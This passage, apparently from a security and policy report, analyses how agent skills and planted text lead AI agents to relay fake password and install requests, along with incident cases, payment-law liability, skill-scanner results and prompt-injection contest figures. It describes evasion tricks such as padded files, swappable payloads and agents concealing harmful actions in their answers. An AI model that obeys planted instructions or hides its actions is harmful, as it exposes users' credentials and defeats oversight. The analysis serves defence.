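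Bravo-Lillo and colleagues argue that operating systems, by asking for passwords in windows that anyone can imitate, have trained people to comply. Their experiment shows that imitation works, but not that habit is the reason, because they didn't vary how used to such windows people were.

Habit alone doesn't explain the results very well. Macs required a password to install software, but Windows, by default, asked an administrator only to click "Yes", so many Windows users would rarely have seen the kind of password box that fooled the most people. The researchers caution against comparing the two systems, because they had put more work into the Windows imitations and the software was different. But familiarity with the real procedure helped some people. One participant became suspicious because an earlier installation of Silverlight "didn't ask for a password".

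The Mac results are relevant to the OpenClaw attacks, where a request to install something comes before the password box. Eight people gave up their password when a window describing the software came first, compared with four when it did not, even though about a quarter of those shown the window never reached the password box. The difference could be chance, but it is consistent with an earlier step making the box seem normal.

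Some of the best evidence for the delegation explanation comes from the people who didn't type a password. In the repeat experiment, 63 people thought the window might be an attempt to steal their password, and another 95 withheld it for other reasons. Among everyone who withheld a password, common reasons were fear that the software would damage the computer and reluctance to install anything new. Many of these people would have had little defence if they had wanted the software. They had hardly any reason to want a stranger's game, but a user who needs a skill to finish a job already has a reason to install it.

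Malware can also produce a better imitation than a web page can. Some participants caught the fake because the user name was blank, the fake wasn't in the centre of the screen, or the Mac's overview of open windows showed that it was only part of the browser. A program running on the computer can look up the user's name and open a real window. On the other hand, more than half of these participants answered at most one of five technical questions correctly. People who install agents may know more, though the evidence that expertise protects people from a deceptive agent is weak.

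### When complying is reasonable

Giving an assistant the credentials it requests can be a sensible policy, although the explanations so far mostly treat it as a mistake. It can be sensible because agents often need keys and most setup requests are legitimate. A person who investigated every request would spend a lot of time to prevent very few thefts.

Suppose that one setup request in 500 is malicious. Suppose also that there is a warning sign, such as a link to an unfamiliar website, which appears in 60% of malicious requests and 5% of honest ones. These figures are invented, but they make the problem easy to see. Bayes' rule, which combines how common something is with how strongly a clue points to it, gives the chance that a request with the warning sign is malicious:

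(0.002 × 0.60) ÷ (0.002 × 0.60 + 0.998 × 0.05) ≈ 0.023

That is about 2%. The same calculation for 50,000 requests looks like this:

| | Warning sign | No warning sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest | 2,495 | 47,405 | 49,900 |
| Total | 2,555 | 47,445 | 50,000 |

The warning sign is 12 times as common in malicious requests as in honest ones. But a user who refuses every request that has it turns down about 42 honest requests for each attack they stop, and still misses 40 of the 100 attacks. After a few dozen false alarms, many people would conclude that the sign means nothing.

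It can still be worth checking requests that have the warning sign. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always exposes an attack, and a theft causes the victim 40 hours of work. Checking the 2,555 requests with the sign would take about 430 hours and save 2,400. Checking all 50,000 would take more than 8,300 hours and save only 4,000. On these numbers, users should be told to check requests with that sign, not to "be suspicious" of every request. Someone with their savings in a cryptocurrency wallet has more to lose and might reasonably check everything.

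The chance that a request with the warning sign is malicious also depends heavily on where the request comes from. If one request in ten were malicious, 57% of those with the warning sign would be. One in ten is close to the share of malicious skills in Koi's first count on ClawHub. The share of malicious requests that users saw may have been quite different, but trust that was reasonable with a well-known company's software could have been reckless with a ClawHub skill. A user who reads the request in the agent's chat window may not realise that the risk is higher.

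People don't seem to judge the risks of a password prompt very accurately. Of the 356 people in the main imitated-dialog experiment who were asked why they hadn't typed a password, 209 worried that the software might harm their computer or steal information, while 173 thought the window might be an attempt to steal their password. More people worried about the software, even though it was the less likely danger because it supposedly came from the company that had made their operating system.

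### Different explanations call for different remedies

| Explanation | What should help if it is right |
|---|---|
| Delegation | Asking for credentials before the task begins or separately from it |
| Automation bias | Occasional simulated attacks, so that users don't expect a perfect record |
| Social response and fluent text | A plainer manner, with outsiders' requests shown in their original wording |
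| Machine heuristic | Reminders that people write the text an assistant reads |
| Habit | Fewer requests for passwords |
| Reasonable trust | Warning signs that rarely appear in honest requests, and quicker checks |

Some of these remedies conflict. An extra prompt might make users stop and think if they are absorbed in a task, but if the problem is habit, they will click through it like the others and could become more likely to fall for the next fake one.

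Labelling an assistant more clearly as a machine could also have opposite effects on different users. It should weaken social responses to the assistant, but Sundar expects it to increase trust among people who believe in the machine heuristic. A designer who wants to protect both groups would have to test the label first.

Habit and reasonable trust both lead users to comply. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues conclude that operating systems should forbid programs to collect the login password through windows that others can imitate. If honest software followed such a rule, people would lose the habit of complying, and a request that broke the rule would be much stronger evidence of an attack. If the warning sign in the worked example appeared in 0.1% of honest requests instead of 5%, only about 50 honest requests would have it, alongside the same 60 malicious ones. A user who saw it would then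 be right to refuse more often than not. The 40 malicious requests without the sign would still get through, and attackers would have a good reason to write more requests without it.

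## Who made the request and what the user consented to

After a theft like the one in the OpenClaw case, the easiest facts to establish count against the user. The user typed the correct password, and either the user or their agent ran the installer. But the user didn't write the request for the password, and if they typed it because of a lie, they may not have consented to what happened next.

### Six parties and one request

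In the OpenClaw case, an attacker supplied the malware, and a skill author, perhaps the same person, wrote the false prerequisite. The ClawHub registry published the skill. The agent's developers built the software that let the agent read the skill file and run commands. The model turned the prerequisite into a message, and the user acted on it.

The model wrote the sentence that the user read, but the skill author is most to blame for the request, because they knew the tool was fake and wanted people to install it. A model can't pay compensation, so any liability for its part would fall on the companies that trained it or connected it to the user's computer.

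Tracing the request to its author is hard. A registry or code-hosting site can identify the account that uploaded a skill, but that account may belong to another victim. In the November campaign, attackers used a developer's stolen token. The site must also have kept the harmful version, since some attackers add the harmful part only after people have started using the skill.

Security software on the user's computer typically records which program started which, what files each program opened and where it connected. The new program's parent is listed as the agent's software if the agent ran the installer, or as the terminal if the user pasted the command. Neither record normally includes the preceding conversation. Security software also doesn't usually record when a password is typed, so investigators infer it from a later action that needed one.

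### A Mac infected through a coding agent

On 23 April 2026, the security company Field Effect handled a case in which its monitoring service detected a Mac downloading and running a file from an untrusted site. The file delivered Atomic Stealer. The commands came from a Cursor session that was running Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor is a code editor with its own built-in AI agent.

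The responders reconstructed most of what happened on the computer. Other researchers had already linked the download site to a ClickFix campaign that used fake troubleshooting guides for Claude Code. Part of the download address imitated an update for n8n, a workflow automation tool, which would look ordinary in a developer's logs. One script checked whether it was running on a virtual machine, as security researchers' test systems often do, and would have stopped if it was. A second script copied the usual browser and keychain data, cloud credentials, and the keys developers use to log in to servers. The upload began less than two minutes after the first download. The malware then installed another program that was disguised as part of macOS and would keep running.

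Investigators could also establish who asked for the password from the decoded script, which contained the text of a dialog titled "macOS" with an "OK" button and no way to cancel. The script tested each password and displayed the dialog again if it was wrong. Later commands used the account password to gain administrator rights, so the user almost certainly typed the correct one. Because the malware included the password in those commands, a log of them can contain it, so investigators have to protect their own records.

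Field Effect is much less certain about how the request reached the agent. It writes that the incident "appears to indicate" a new technique, in which attackers trick a coding agent's user into having it download malware. It has not published a lure, a conversation or an approval dialog. The developer may have found a fake guide and pasted its instructions into Claude Code, which is closest to Field Effect's reading. In that case, the attackers deceived the developer through a website, and the agent only carried out the developer's order. Claude Code may instead have found the guide while looking for a fix and presented it to the developer as the solution, which would be agent-mediated phishing. The published evidence doesn't rule out either account.

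Field Effect says the Cursor agent directly executed all the malicious commands. But it uses the same phrase for the commands that copied Telegram data and browser cookies, which clearly came from the malware's script. The phrase therefore shows that the commands originated in the Cursor session, not that the model chose them. A command that a developer pasted into Cursor's built-in terminal could leave a similar trail.

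The developer's session also continued during the theft, so harmless downloads and file operations are mixed in with the malicious ones. Coding agents routinely download scripts and open many files in quick succession. Field Effect recommends auditing the agent's use of a few sensitive commands. That would help a security team catch the download, but the team still wouldn't know who had asked for it.

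### Changes to Microsoft chatbots that left no record

Sometimes the relevant record doesn't exist. While researching CoPhish, the attack that uses a chatbot on Microsoft's own website, Datadog's researchers noticed that some of their changes to chatbots weren't appearing in Microsoft 365's audit log. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes their follow-up tests, in which they changed a chatbot's authentication settings, conversation logging, sharing list and published version. None of these changes had appeared in the log a day later, although Microsoft's documentation listed all four as events logged by default.

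Someone with permission to edit a chatbot could have removed the sign-in requirement, turned off conversation logging and published the result. They could then have questioned the chatbot anonymously about the company's internal data. The security team would have had no record of the changes or of the conversation.

Datadog reported the problem on 2 September 2025. Microsoft rated it "important" and fixed all four gaps by early October. In November, changes to authentication and conversation logging were again missing from the log in some or all of Datadog's tests. Microsoft's engineers said in March 2026 that they couldn't reproduce this, and Datadog was still seeing inconsistent logging when it published its findings that month.

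Datadog doesn't report that anyone exploited the gaps. The gaps also didn't include CoPhish's central step, editing the chatbot's sign-in routine, which Datadog says security teams can detect. But because of the gaps, an empty audit log is poor evidence that nobody tampered with a chatbot. If a chatbot starts sending colleagues to a false sign-in page, the employee whose name is on it might find it hard to prove that someone else changed it.

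### Records that would settle who wrote the request

An investigator would need four records to say who made a request, and would have to be able to match them by time.

| Record | What it can establish | What it can't establish alone |
|---|---|---|
| The source text, in the exact version the agent read | Whether an outsider wrote the request | Whether the agent passed it on |
| The agent's message to the user | What the user read before acting | Where the agent's claim came from |
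| The tool call, meaning the structured output with which the model orders an action | Whether the model ordered the installation | Whether the user knew about it |
| The owner of the dialog, meaning the program that displayed the password box | Which program received the password | Why the user expected the box |

The source text and the agent's message are most useful when compared. If both mention the same nonexistent component, whoever wrote the source invented it. If only the message mentions it, the model may have made it up, since models sometimes invent the names of software packages. The user could then have installed something harmful without any attacker planting a request. For an email, the source text is the underlying HTML, not the visible text.

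The presence or absence of a tool call distinguishes a silent installation from one the user carried out. If the model issued the command through a tool call and there is no message about it, nobody asked the user for anything at that stage. If there is a message but no tool call, and the installer started from a terminal, the user probably ran it by hand.

Different people hold these records. The source text may be on a website that the attacker has since taken down, and the conversation may be on the user's computer or the agent vendor's servers. Asking the agent what happened is a poor substitute for the records, because planted text can also instruct an agent to hide what it did. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the mail agent deleted the evidence. Keeping complete records creates a privacy and security risk, since a full transcript is likely to contain passwords and private mail.

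### Permissions and secrets

Even complete records may show only that "the user approved it", and that phrase covers several different acts.

A user may approve a specific action, such as running one command now. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts of this kind at least some of the time. This is the clearest form of permission because the user decides on the action when it matters, but it still depends on an accurate description of the action. Michael and Roesner also point out that people often grant too much when they face too many prompts.

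A standing permission covers actions that nobody has thought of yet. Someone who chooses "always allow", or who let an agent control Finder weeks ago to tidy a folder, agreed to a type of action for a purpose they had in mind, but the computer applies the permission to any purpose. In some designs, users express even less. Of the 21 research proposals that Michael and Roesner surveyed, five have the system predict what the user would allow, without the user's instructions. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, gave the researchers no way to set permissions for that browser. Such a system may well do what the user would have wanted, but it is a stretch to say that the user consented to it.

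Typing a password discloses a secret, and the user can't limit what the recipient does with it. A Mac user who types a password to finish an installation means to approve only that installation, but whoever receives the password can also open the keychain. The user can't withdraw a stolen password as they could a permission, so it works until somebody changes it. Granting access through OAuth gives a permission the user can revoke later, but it also creates a token that is itself a secret.

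In the silent installations that Trend Micro saw, the user never approved the fake tool. They had at most given the agent general permission to run commands, and then disclosed a password. An employer who reads "user entered credentials" in an incident report could easily conclude that the employee had agreed to the installation as well.

### Whether a deceived user has consented

People consent to specific things, so whether a deceived person has consented depends on what the lie was about. Common-law courts have long distinguished lies about what a person is doing from lies about why they should do it. Someone who signs away a house believing the paper is a receipt hasn't agreed to a sale. But if they knowingly sell the house because the buyer lied about their plans, they have made an agreement, though they can usually cancel it.

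A user who types a password into a fake macOS dialog believes they are identifying themselves to their own computer, but they are sending the password to a stranger. They typed it voluntarily but did not consent to that disclosure.

A user who installs the fake OpenClawCLI has consented to a different installation from the one that takes place, because the agent told them it was a missing component of OpenClaw and no such component exists. This case is slightly harder to judge because the user knows they are installing a program and that programs can be dangerous, so one could say they took a chance.

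CoPhish is the hardest case because Microsoft's genuine consent screen lists the permissions accurately. The victim knows that the application will be able to read their mail and is wrong only about who runs it, much like a house seller who believed the buyer's lie. The attacker still has no right to the mail, but Microsoft can reasonably argue for treating the click as valid until someone reports the fraud.

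Whether a user's click counts as consent depends on who is relying on it. Attackers can't defend themselves by pointing to consent they obtained by lying. Companies that had no part in the lie have a stronger case, because they process millions of approvals and can't ask each user what they meant. If users could cancel any approval later by saying they had misunderstood it, companies couldn't rely on approvals at all.

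An agent's vendor is more involved, because its product may have shown the user the false description. In many coding agents, the model under attack also writes the summary that the user approves. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, reports that vendors notified of misleading approval dialogs classed them as outside their current threat models. A threat model defines which attacks a product should withstand, and vendors are free to limit it. But a vendor that doesn't commit to keeping its approval dialogs accurate can't easily argue that a user who clicked "Allow" knew what they were allowing. Weng calls the missing guarantee Consent Integrity.

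### The case for holding users responsible

The opposing view is that users are responsible for what they install. They chose to give a program access to their accounts, and it saves them time. Many also added a stranger's skill or turned off approvals because the prompts were annoying. Nobody else can see everything that happens on their computer. If somebody else always paid for the losses, users would have less reason to be careful, and more cautious people would share the cost through higher fees. In a company, a stolen key can also expose customers who never chose to use an agent.

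Some banks have adopted a version of this view for agents that handle money. Wells Fargo is telling customers that they are responsible for what their AI agents do with their money, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents*, 2026).

This argument is about responsibility, and it can succeed even if the user didn't consent. Someone who leaves the front door open hasn't agreed to a burglary, but their insurer may still refuse to pay. The argument is fairly strong against a person who let an agent run any command from any source without asking, but weak against one who typed a password into a good imitation of a system dialog, as many participants did in Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' experiment.

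Responsibility should also depend on who could have prevented the theft most easily. A registry can check a skill once for everyone who might download it, whereas each user who checks the same skill repeats the work. Making users pay for thefts wouldn't help them recognise a fake dialog, but it might persuade some of them to stop installing skills from strangers, which would prevent some thefts. A reasonable division would hold users responsible for choices they understood, such as turning off approvals, and for reporting a theft quickly once they discover it. Registries and vendors would be responsible for false descriptions that reach users through their products.

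### Deceived customers in US payment law

Payment law has dealt with tricked customers for decades, and it mostly avoids the question of whether they consented. In the United States, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers it for most institutions.

A transfer is unauthorised under Regulation E if someone other than the consumer initiated it without actual authority and the consumer got no benefit from it. The rule makes an exception for people to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, a term that includes codes as well as cards. But under the official interpretation, a transfer is still unauthorised if the thief obtained the access device through fraud, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) explains. A customer who is tricked into giving away a password has therefore not furnished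 it, even if a bank argues otherwise.

Under the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* (2021), a consumer who is tricked into providing account information hasn't furnished an access device. One example in the FAQs is a criminal who uses phishing or other methods to get into a consumer's computer and watch them enter their login details, which is close to what an infostealer does. It shouldn't matter that the false request came through an assistant, because the test is who made the transfer and how they got the credentials.

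Carelessness doesn't increase the customer's share of the loss, even if they wrote their PIN on the card. Their share depends on how quickly they report the theft. It is generally at most $50 if they notify the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and it can rise to $500 or more if they wait longer. A bank can't remove these rights by contract.

The FAQs explain the rule and aren't law, but on its *Electronic Fund Transfers* page the CFPB directs readers to them as industry guidance.

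Regulation E leaves large gaps for victims of Atomic Stealer. It covers accounts that a financial institution holds for personal or household use, which excludes business accounts and cryptocurrency in a wallet that the owner controls with a recovery phrase. It doesn't cover stolen files, GitHub tokens or a bill run up with an API key. It also generally doesn't cover payments that consumers were tricked into making themselves. A proposed amendment before the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would define a new category, the "unauthorized or fraudulently induced electronic fund transfer", which, judging by its name, would include such payments.

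### Deceived customers in EU payment law

EU law also protects customers whose credentials a criminal has used, but it lets banks raise the customer's carelessness later. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled that order on 15 October 2026. In the case, a woman in Poland was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to confirm the sale. The link led to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief transferred about €700. She told the bank the next day, but it refused a refund, saying she had been grossly negligent.

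According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-70/25* (2026), the bank had to refund her first, by the end of the next business day. It could have refused only if it had reasonable grounds to suspect her of fraud and had reported them to the authorities. It may still sue her to recover the money, but it must prove gross negligence. If banks did not have to refund first, each victim would have to go to court to get their money back.

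The Polish court must decide whether the customer was grossly negligent. The current EU directive's example of gross negligence is keeping credentials beside the payment card where others can easily read them. Very similar behaviour makes no difference to the customer's liability under Regulation E, so the same careless customer could owe the bank the whole loss in Europe and little or nothing in the United States.

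No known ruling decides whether following an assistant's request is grossly negligent. A bank could argue that everyone knows not to install unknown software. The customer could answer that the request came from a program they had good reason to trust, and that most people in Li and colleagues' study missed the attacks altogether, which makes it hard to describe the mistake as extreme carelessness.

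The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, adopted it by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved it on 1 December. *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (The Portugal Brief, 2026) reports that the final vote is due on 14 December. The regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so probably not before autumn 2028.

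According to the law firm Linklaters' summary of the agreement, the new regulation will treat a transaction that a fraudster initiates or changes as unauthorised and make the payment provider liable. The regulation also requires refunds for some payments that customers make themselves. If a criminal pretends to be the customer's bank and uses a channel associated with the bank, such as its phone number, the bank must refund the payment unless it has good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The customer must report the fraud to the police.

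This new refund probably wouldn't help someone who sent money because of a false warning in an email summary. The warning would have appeared in Gemini or Copilot, not in one of the bank's channels, and it might have impersonated Google or Microsoft instead of the bank. The refund rule also still excludes payments to someone posing as a relative, courier or police officer.

### Rules for agents as intermediaries

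As of early December 2026, no published court ruling or regulator's decision appears to address an assistant that passes a criminal's request to its own user. The disputes so far concern agents that move money themselves.

In November, several large US banks changed their terms to make customers fully liable for mistaken transfers by AI assistants, according to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026). PYMNTS reports in *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) that California is examining whether such terms unfairly shift losses to customers. The state has not reached a decision, but its inquiry seems to be the closest any regulator has come to addressing the subject.

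Because US law doesn't let customers sign away their rights, the new terms can't make them pay for an unauthorised transfer, but the terms may affect which transfers count as unauthorised. Suppose a customer gives an agent their bank login, and hidden text in an email makes the agent pay a criminal. The bank could argue that the customer furnished the login and therefore authorised whatever the agent did, at least until the customer told the bank to stop. The customer could argue that the criminal initiated the payment by fraud, using the agent as a tool. Regulation E refers to transfers by a "person", and its drafters weren't thinking of software that a stranger's email can redirect.

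A customer who typed a password into the malware's dialog has a simpler case than one whose agent made the payment, because a thief logged in and took the money. But the customer may have trouble proving this, because a thief who uses the right password from the victim's own computer can look just like the victim or the victim's agent. Even when an agent is honest, a bank may see what the agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to lawsuits.

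## Screening skills and training models to refuse

A registry can refuse to distribute a malicious skill, and a model can refuse to follow one. Either would stop the attack before the user has to decide anything. Both defences improved in 2026, but they still have to allow legitimate requests for software and keys, and attackers imitate those requests.

### How scanners examine a skill

Signature scanning compares a file with known malware. The simplest version computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes, and looks it up in a database of previously analysed files. Antivirus engines also search files for code found in known malware. These methods work fairly well on a program like Atomic Stealer, which many criminals reuse.

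Antivirus scanners work badly on a skill with a fake prerequisite, because the harmful program isn't in the skill. VirusTotal describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance", whose ZIP file contained almost no code. No antivirus engine flagged it. Its instructions sent Windows users to a program on GitHub and Mac users to a script on a text-sharing site. When VirusTotal scanned the program that Mac users would eventually get, 16 engines flagged it. To catch the skill, a scanner would have to interpret the instructions, follow the link and examine what was there. Unit 42 points out that using a text-sharing site also lets attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill.

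A scanner can't reject such a skill for breaking the format's rules either, because, as Meller notes, the format places no restrictions on the instructions.

Language-model review is meant to fill this gap. VirusTotal's version, Code Insight, gives the whole skill to Google's Gemini 3 Flash, starting with SKILL.md and including any scripts. The model summarises what the skill does, such as downloading and running outside code or reading sensitive data, and disregards its stated purpose. It identified the download required by the "Yahoo Finance" skill as a typical way to deliver malware.

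The reviewing model still has to judge whether a download is malicious, since many legitimate skills need to download files. It also reads text that the attacker wrote, so a skill could contain instructions aimed at the reviewer.

### What ClawHub added, and what it missed

In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. The process starts with a hash of each uploaded skill, according to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*. ITDigest reports that ClawHub also uploads the full skill for Code Insight to review and rescans all active skills daily. ClawHub blocks downloads of skills labeled malicious and adds warnings to suspicious ones, according to Cyber Security News' *OpenClaw Partners with VirusTotal to Secure AI Agent Skill Marketplace*. OpenClaw told users the scanning was "not a silver bullet".

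Snyk audited the registry and found that 36.8% of published skills had at least one security flaw, according to *SoK* (2026), an academic survey of agent skills. Of the 3,984 skills, 283 (7.1%) exposed credentials in plain text, for example in logs. Such a skill may be badly written rather than malicious, but its user can still lose a key.

Snyk also showed that removing a single skill helps little. ClawHub took down a fake version of its own command-line tool on 3 February, but Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a variant with a slightly different name that was still available and had almost 100 installations.

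The five harmful skills that Unit 42 found between February and May got past the new scanning. ClawHub's automated audit gave one of the two fake TradingView assistants a "Pass" and the other no verdict, although both contained the usual fake prerequisite. The skill that delivered Atomic Stealer had its harmful command at the start of a README file, followed by 22 megabytes of meaningless characters. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict.

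The skill that steered users to financial products downloaded its list of recommendations from the publisher's website each time it ran. The publisher could change what the agent recommended without changing the skill, and a daily rescan of the skill's files wouldn't detect the change. A publisher could use the same method to add a prerequisite after the skill has passed its scan.

Unit 42 was looking for skills that had got through, so its five cases don't show how often the scanning fails.

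### Three scanners that rarely agree

By the end of May, ClawHub was using three scanners. VirusTotal looks mainly for known malware in a skill's files. A static analyser searches the text and code for patterns such as exposed keys or downloads from untrusted sources. NVIDIA's SkillSpector uses a language model, among other methods, to assess what a skill's instructions would let an agent do. ClawScan, which runs almost entirely on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then gives a final verdict based on the three results and information about the skill's origin.

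*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 67,453 skills. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they are assessing their own organisations' tools, but the results aren't flattering.

| Final verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static analysis | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
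| Clean | 41,743 | 1,847 | 1,355 | 13,633 | 26,470 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 3,228 | 3,053 | 19,209 | 5,333 |
| Malicious | 206 | 150 | 26 | 14 | 50 |

More than half of all skills were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, but 82% of those were flagged by only one. All three flagged only 468 skills. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry relying on one scanner would miss whatever that scanner misses.

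SkillSpector reads a skill's instructions, where a fake prerequisite would appear. It flagged nearly half the registry, but only 14 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict. Koc and colleagues attribute this to the evidence behind those verdicts, which was mostly in bundled programs or in the skill's origin and moderation history. This doesn't establish what happened to skills whose only fault was a false instruction. They may have been rare by then, or ClawScan may have labelled them suspicious, which leaves them available with a warning. Static analysis found untrusted installation sources in 250 skills, more than the 206 with malicious verdicts, so at least some of those 250 must have remained available.

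The verdicts are automated, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth. The verdicts also cover abuse that isn't aimed at the user. One skill labeled "malicious" openly offered to get a browser past CAPTCHAs and bot detection, which is abusive but may be what the person installing it wants.

### Why most flagged skills can be harmless

*ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 public OpenClaw skills against OWASP's Top 10 for applications built on language models, which is older than OWASP's list for agents. It judged 49 (1.9%) likely to be malicious. One collected LinkedIn passwords and two-factor secrets through a disguised installer, and another extracted the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A third, "buy-anything", took full credit card details and made purchases by itself.

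The last example shows how much judgement the label involves, since any shopping skill needs a way to pay. The audit also lists "Sensitive Information Disclosure" for 92.4% of malicious skills, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage, so some of its statistics probably describe a larger group. The figure of 49 is best treated as a rough estimate. Koi's first audit covered about as many skills and found seven times as many malicious ones.

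Even a rough estimate shows the problem a registry faces. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. Among the 2,556 skills, it would flag about 47 of the 49 bad ones and 125 of the 2,507 good ones. That makes 172 flagged skills, of which only 27% are malicious. The same imaginary scanner gives very different results at other base rates, meaning the share of skills that are malicious to begin with:

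| Base rate taken from | Malicious skills | Skills flagged | Flagged skills that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi's first audit | 341 of 2,857 (12%) | 450 | 324 (72%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 49 of 2,556 (1.9%) | 172 | 47 (27%) |
| ClawScan's verdicts | 206 of 67,453 (0.3%) | 3,558 | 196 (6%) |

As a registry removes malicious skills and attracts more honest ones, a growing share of its alarms are false. At 15 minutes per flagged skill, manual review would take about 43 hours in the second row and almost 900 in the third. If the registry in the third row blocked every flagged skill instead, it would turn away 17 honest publishers for every malicious one.

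Requiring two scanners to agree reduces false alarms, but it can miss most malicious skills if the scanners look for different things. If a second scanner were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's, the 125 false alarms in the second row would fall to about six, and the two would still catch 44 of the 49 malicious skills. ClawHub's scanners, however, look for different things. VirusTotal and SkillSpector can't both have flagged more than 14 of the 206 malicious skills, so requiring both to agree would have missed at least 93% of them.

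ClawHub's middle category avoids some of these mistakes by leaving the decision to the user. But it covers 38% of the registry, and users are unlikely to take a warning very seriously when they see it that often.

### A contest to hijack agents unnoticed

If a malicious skill or email reaches an agent, the next defence is the model's training to recognise planted instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a public competition that tested how well this training works. The security company Gray Swan ran the competition, which had $40,000 in prizes, with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants attempted about 272,000 attacks against 13 models.

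The competition had 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario started with an ordinary request from a user and gave the attacker control of one piece of text that the agent would read. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The attacker wrote part of a marketing email and had to use it to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

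An attack usually had to pass two checks. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked whether the agent's final answer hid this from the user. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because most users see only the final answer. The full record of an agent's actions is often available but too long for anyone to read.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates count every attempt, including a beginner's first guesses, so they understate what a skilled and persistent attacker can do. Participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. But they could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages that a criminal emailing strangers wouldn't have.

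One attack template, which told the model that it was in a simulation with a control panel, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models with only small changes. The researchers also took 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and tried them on the other models. Between 44% and 81% succeeded, depending on the model. An attacker who doesn't know which model a victim uses could therefore develop an attack against the strongest one and expect it to work on many others.

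The models also differed in how often their final answers concealed the harmful action. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took that action, its final answer passed the second check about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Opus 4.5. Users of Opus 4.5 would therefore have had some sign that something was wrong more often.

Phishing through an agent needs a different kind of concealment, because the attacker wants the user to see the request and must hide only its source. If an agent told its user to install a missing component, the answer would have failed the competition's test if it revealed the attack, but it might still serve a criminal if the user believed it. The competition is therefore a better guide to silent installations than to requests that the user has to carry out.

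### Newer models and repeated attacks

Developers publish a new model's test results in a system card. Anthropic published the one for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a 0% success rate for attacks on browser agents across 129 scenarios. In a more general test by Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, down from 5.5% with Opus 4.8.

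That is a large improvement in less than a year. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results of a Gray Swan test with very strong attacks, in which Opus 4.5 gave way 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, ten attempts would succeed 38% of the time and 100 would succeed more than 99% of the time:

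1 − (1 − 0.047)^10 ≈ 0.38

1 − (1 − 0.047)^100 ≈ 0.99

The gap at 100 attempts suggests that the model was vulnerable to some attacks and resisted others no matter how often the attacker tried. Repetition still helps the attacker a great deal, and it takes little effort for someone who can send another email or upload another skill.

Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6, released in February, succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attacks would succeed was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. Opus 5 could still fail occasionally despite its 0% result, because a model with a true failure rate of 2% would have about a 7% chance of passing 129 independent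 tests.

Resistance doesn't improve with every release either. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz notes that the model got somewhat worse at resisting prompt injection, and suspects that Anthropic had dropped some of the relevant training because it made the model less honest. In June, Anthropic reported in its system card that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark. But researchers cited in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that the card also showed Mythos 5 and its safeguards blocking injections less effectively, under a headline they considered reassuring. The Opus 5 results therefore may not hold for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November.

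### Why some attacks may always work

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that no amount of training will make an agent completely safe. The paper says developers are wrong to treat injection as a problem of instructions hidden in data, and gives the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email can fool the agent without a hidden command, because the agent can't tell from the text whether the approval is real.

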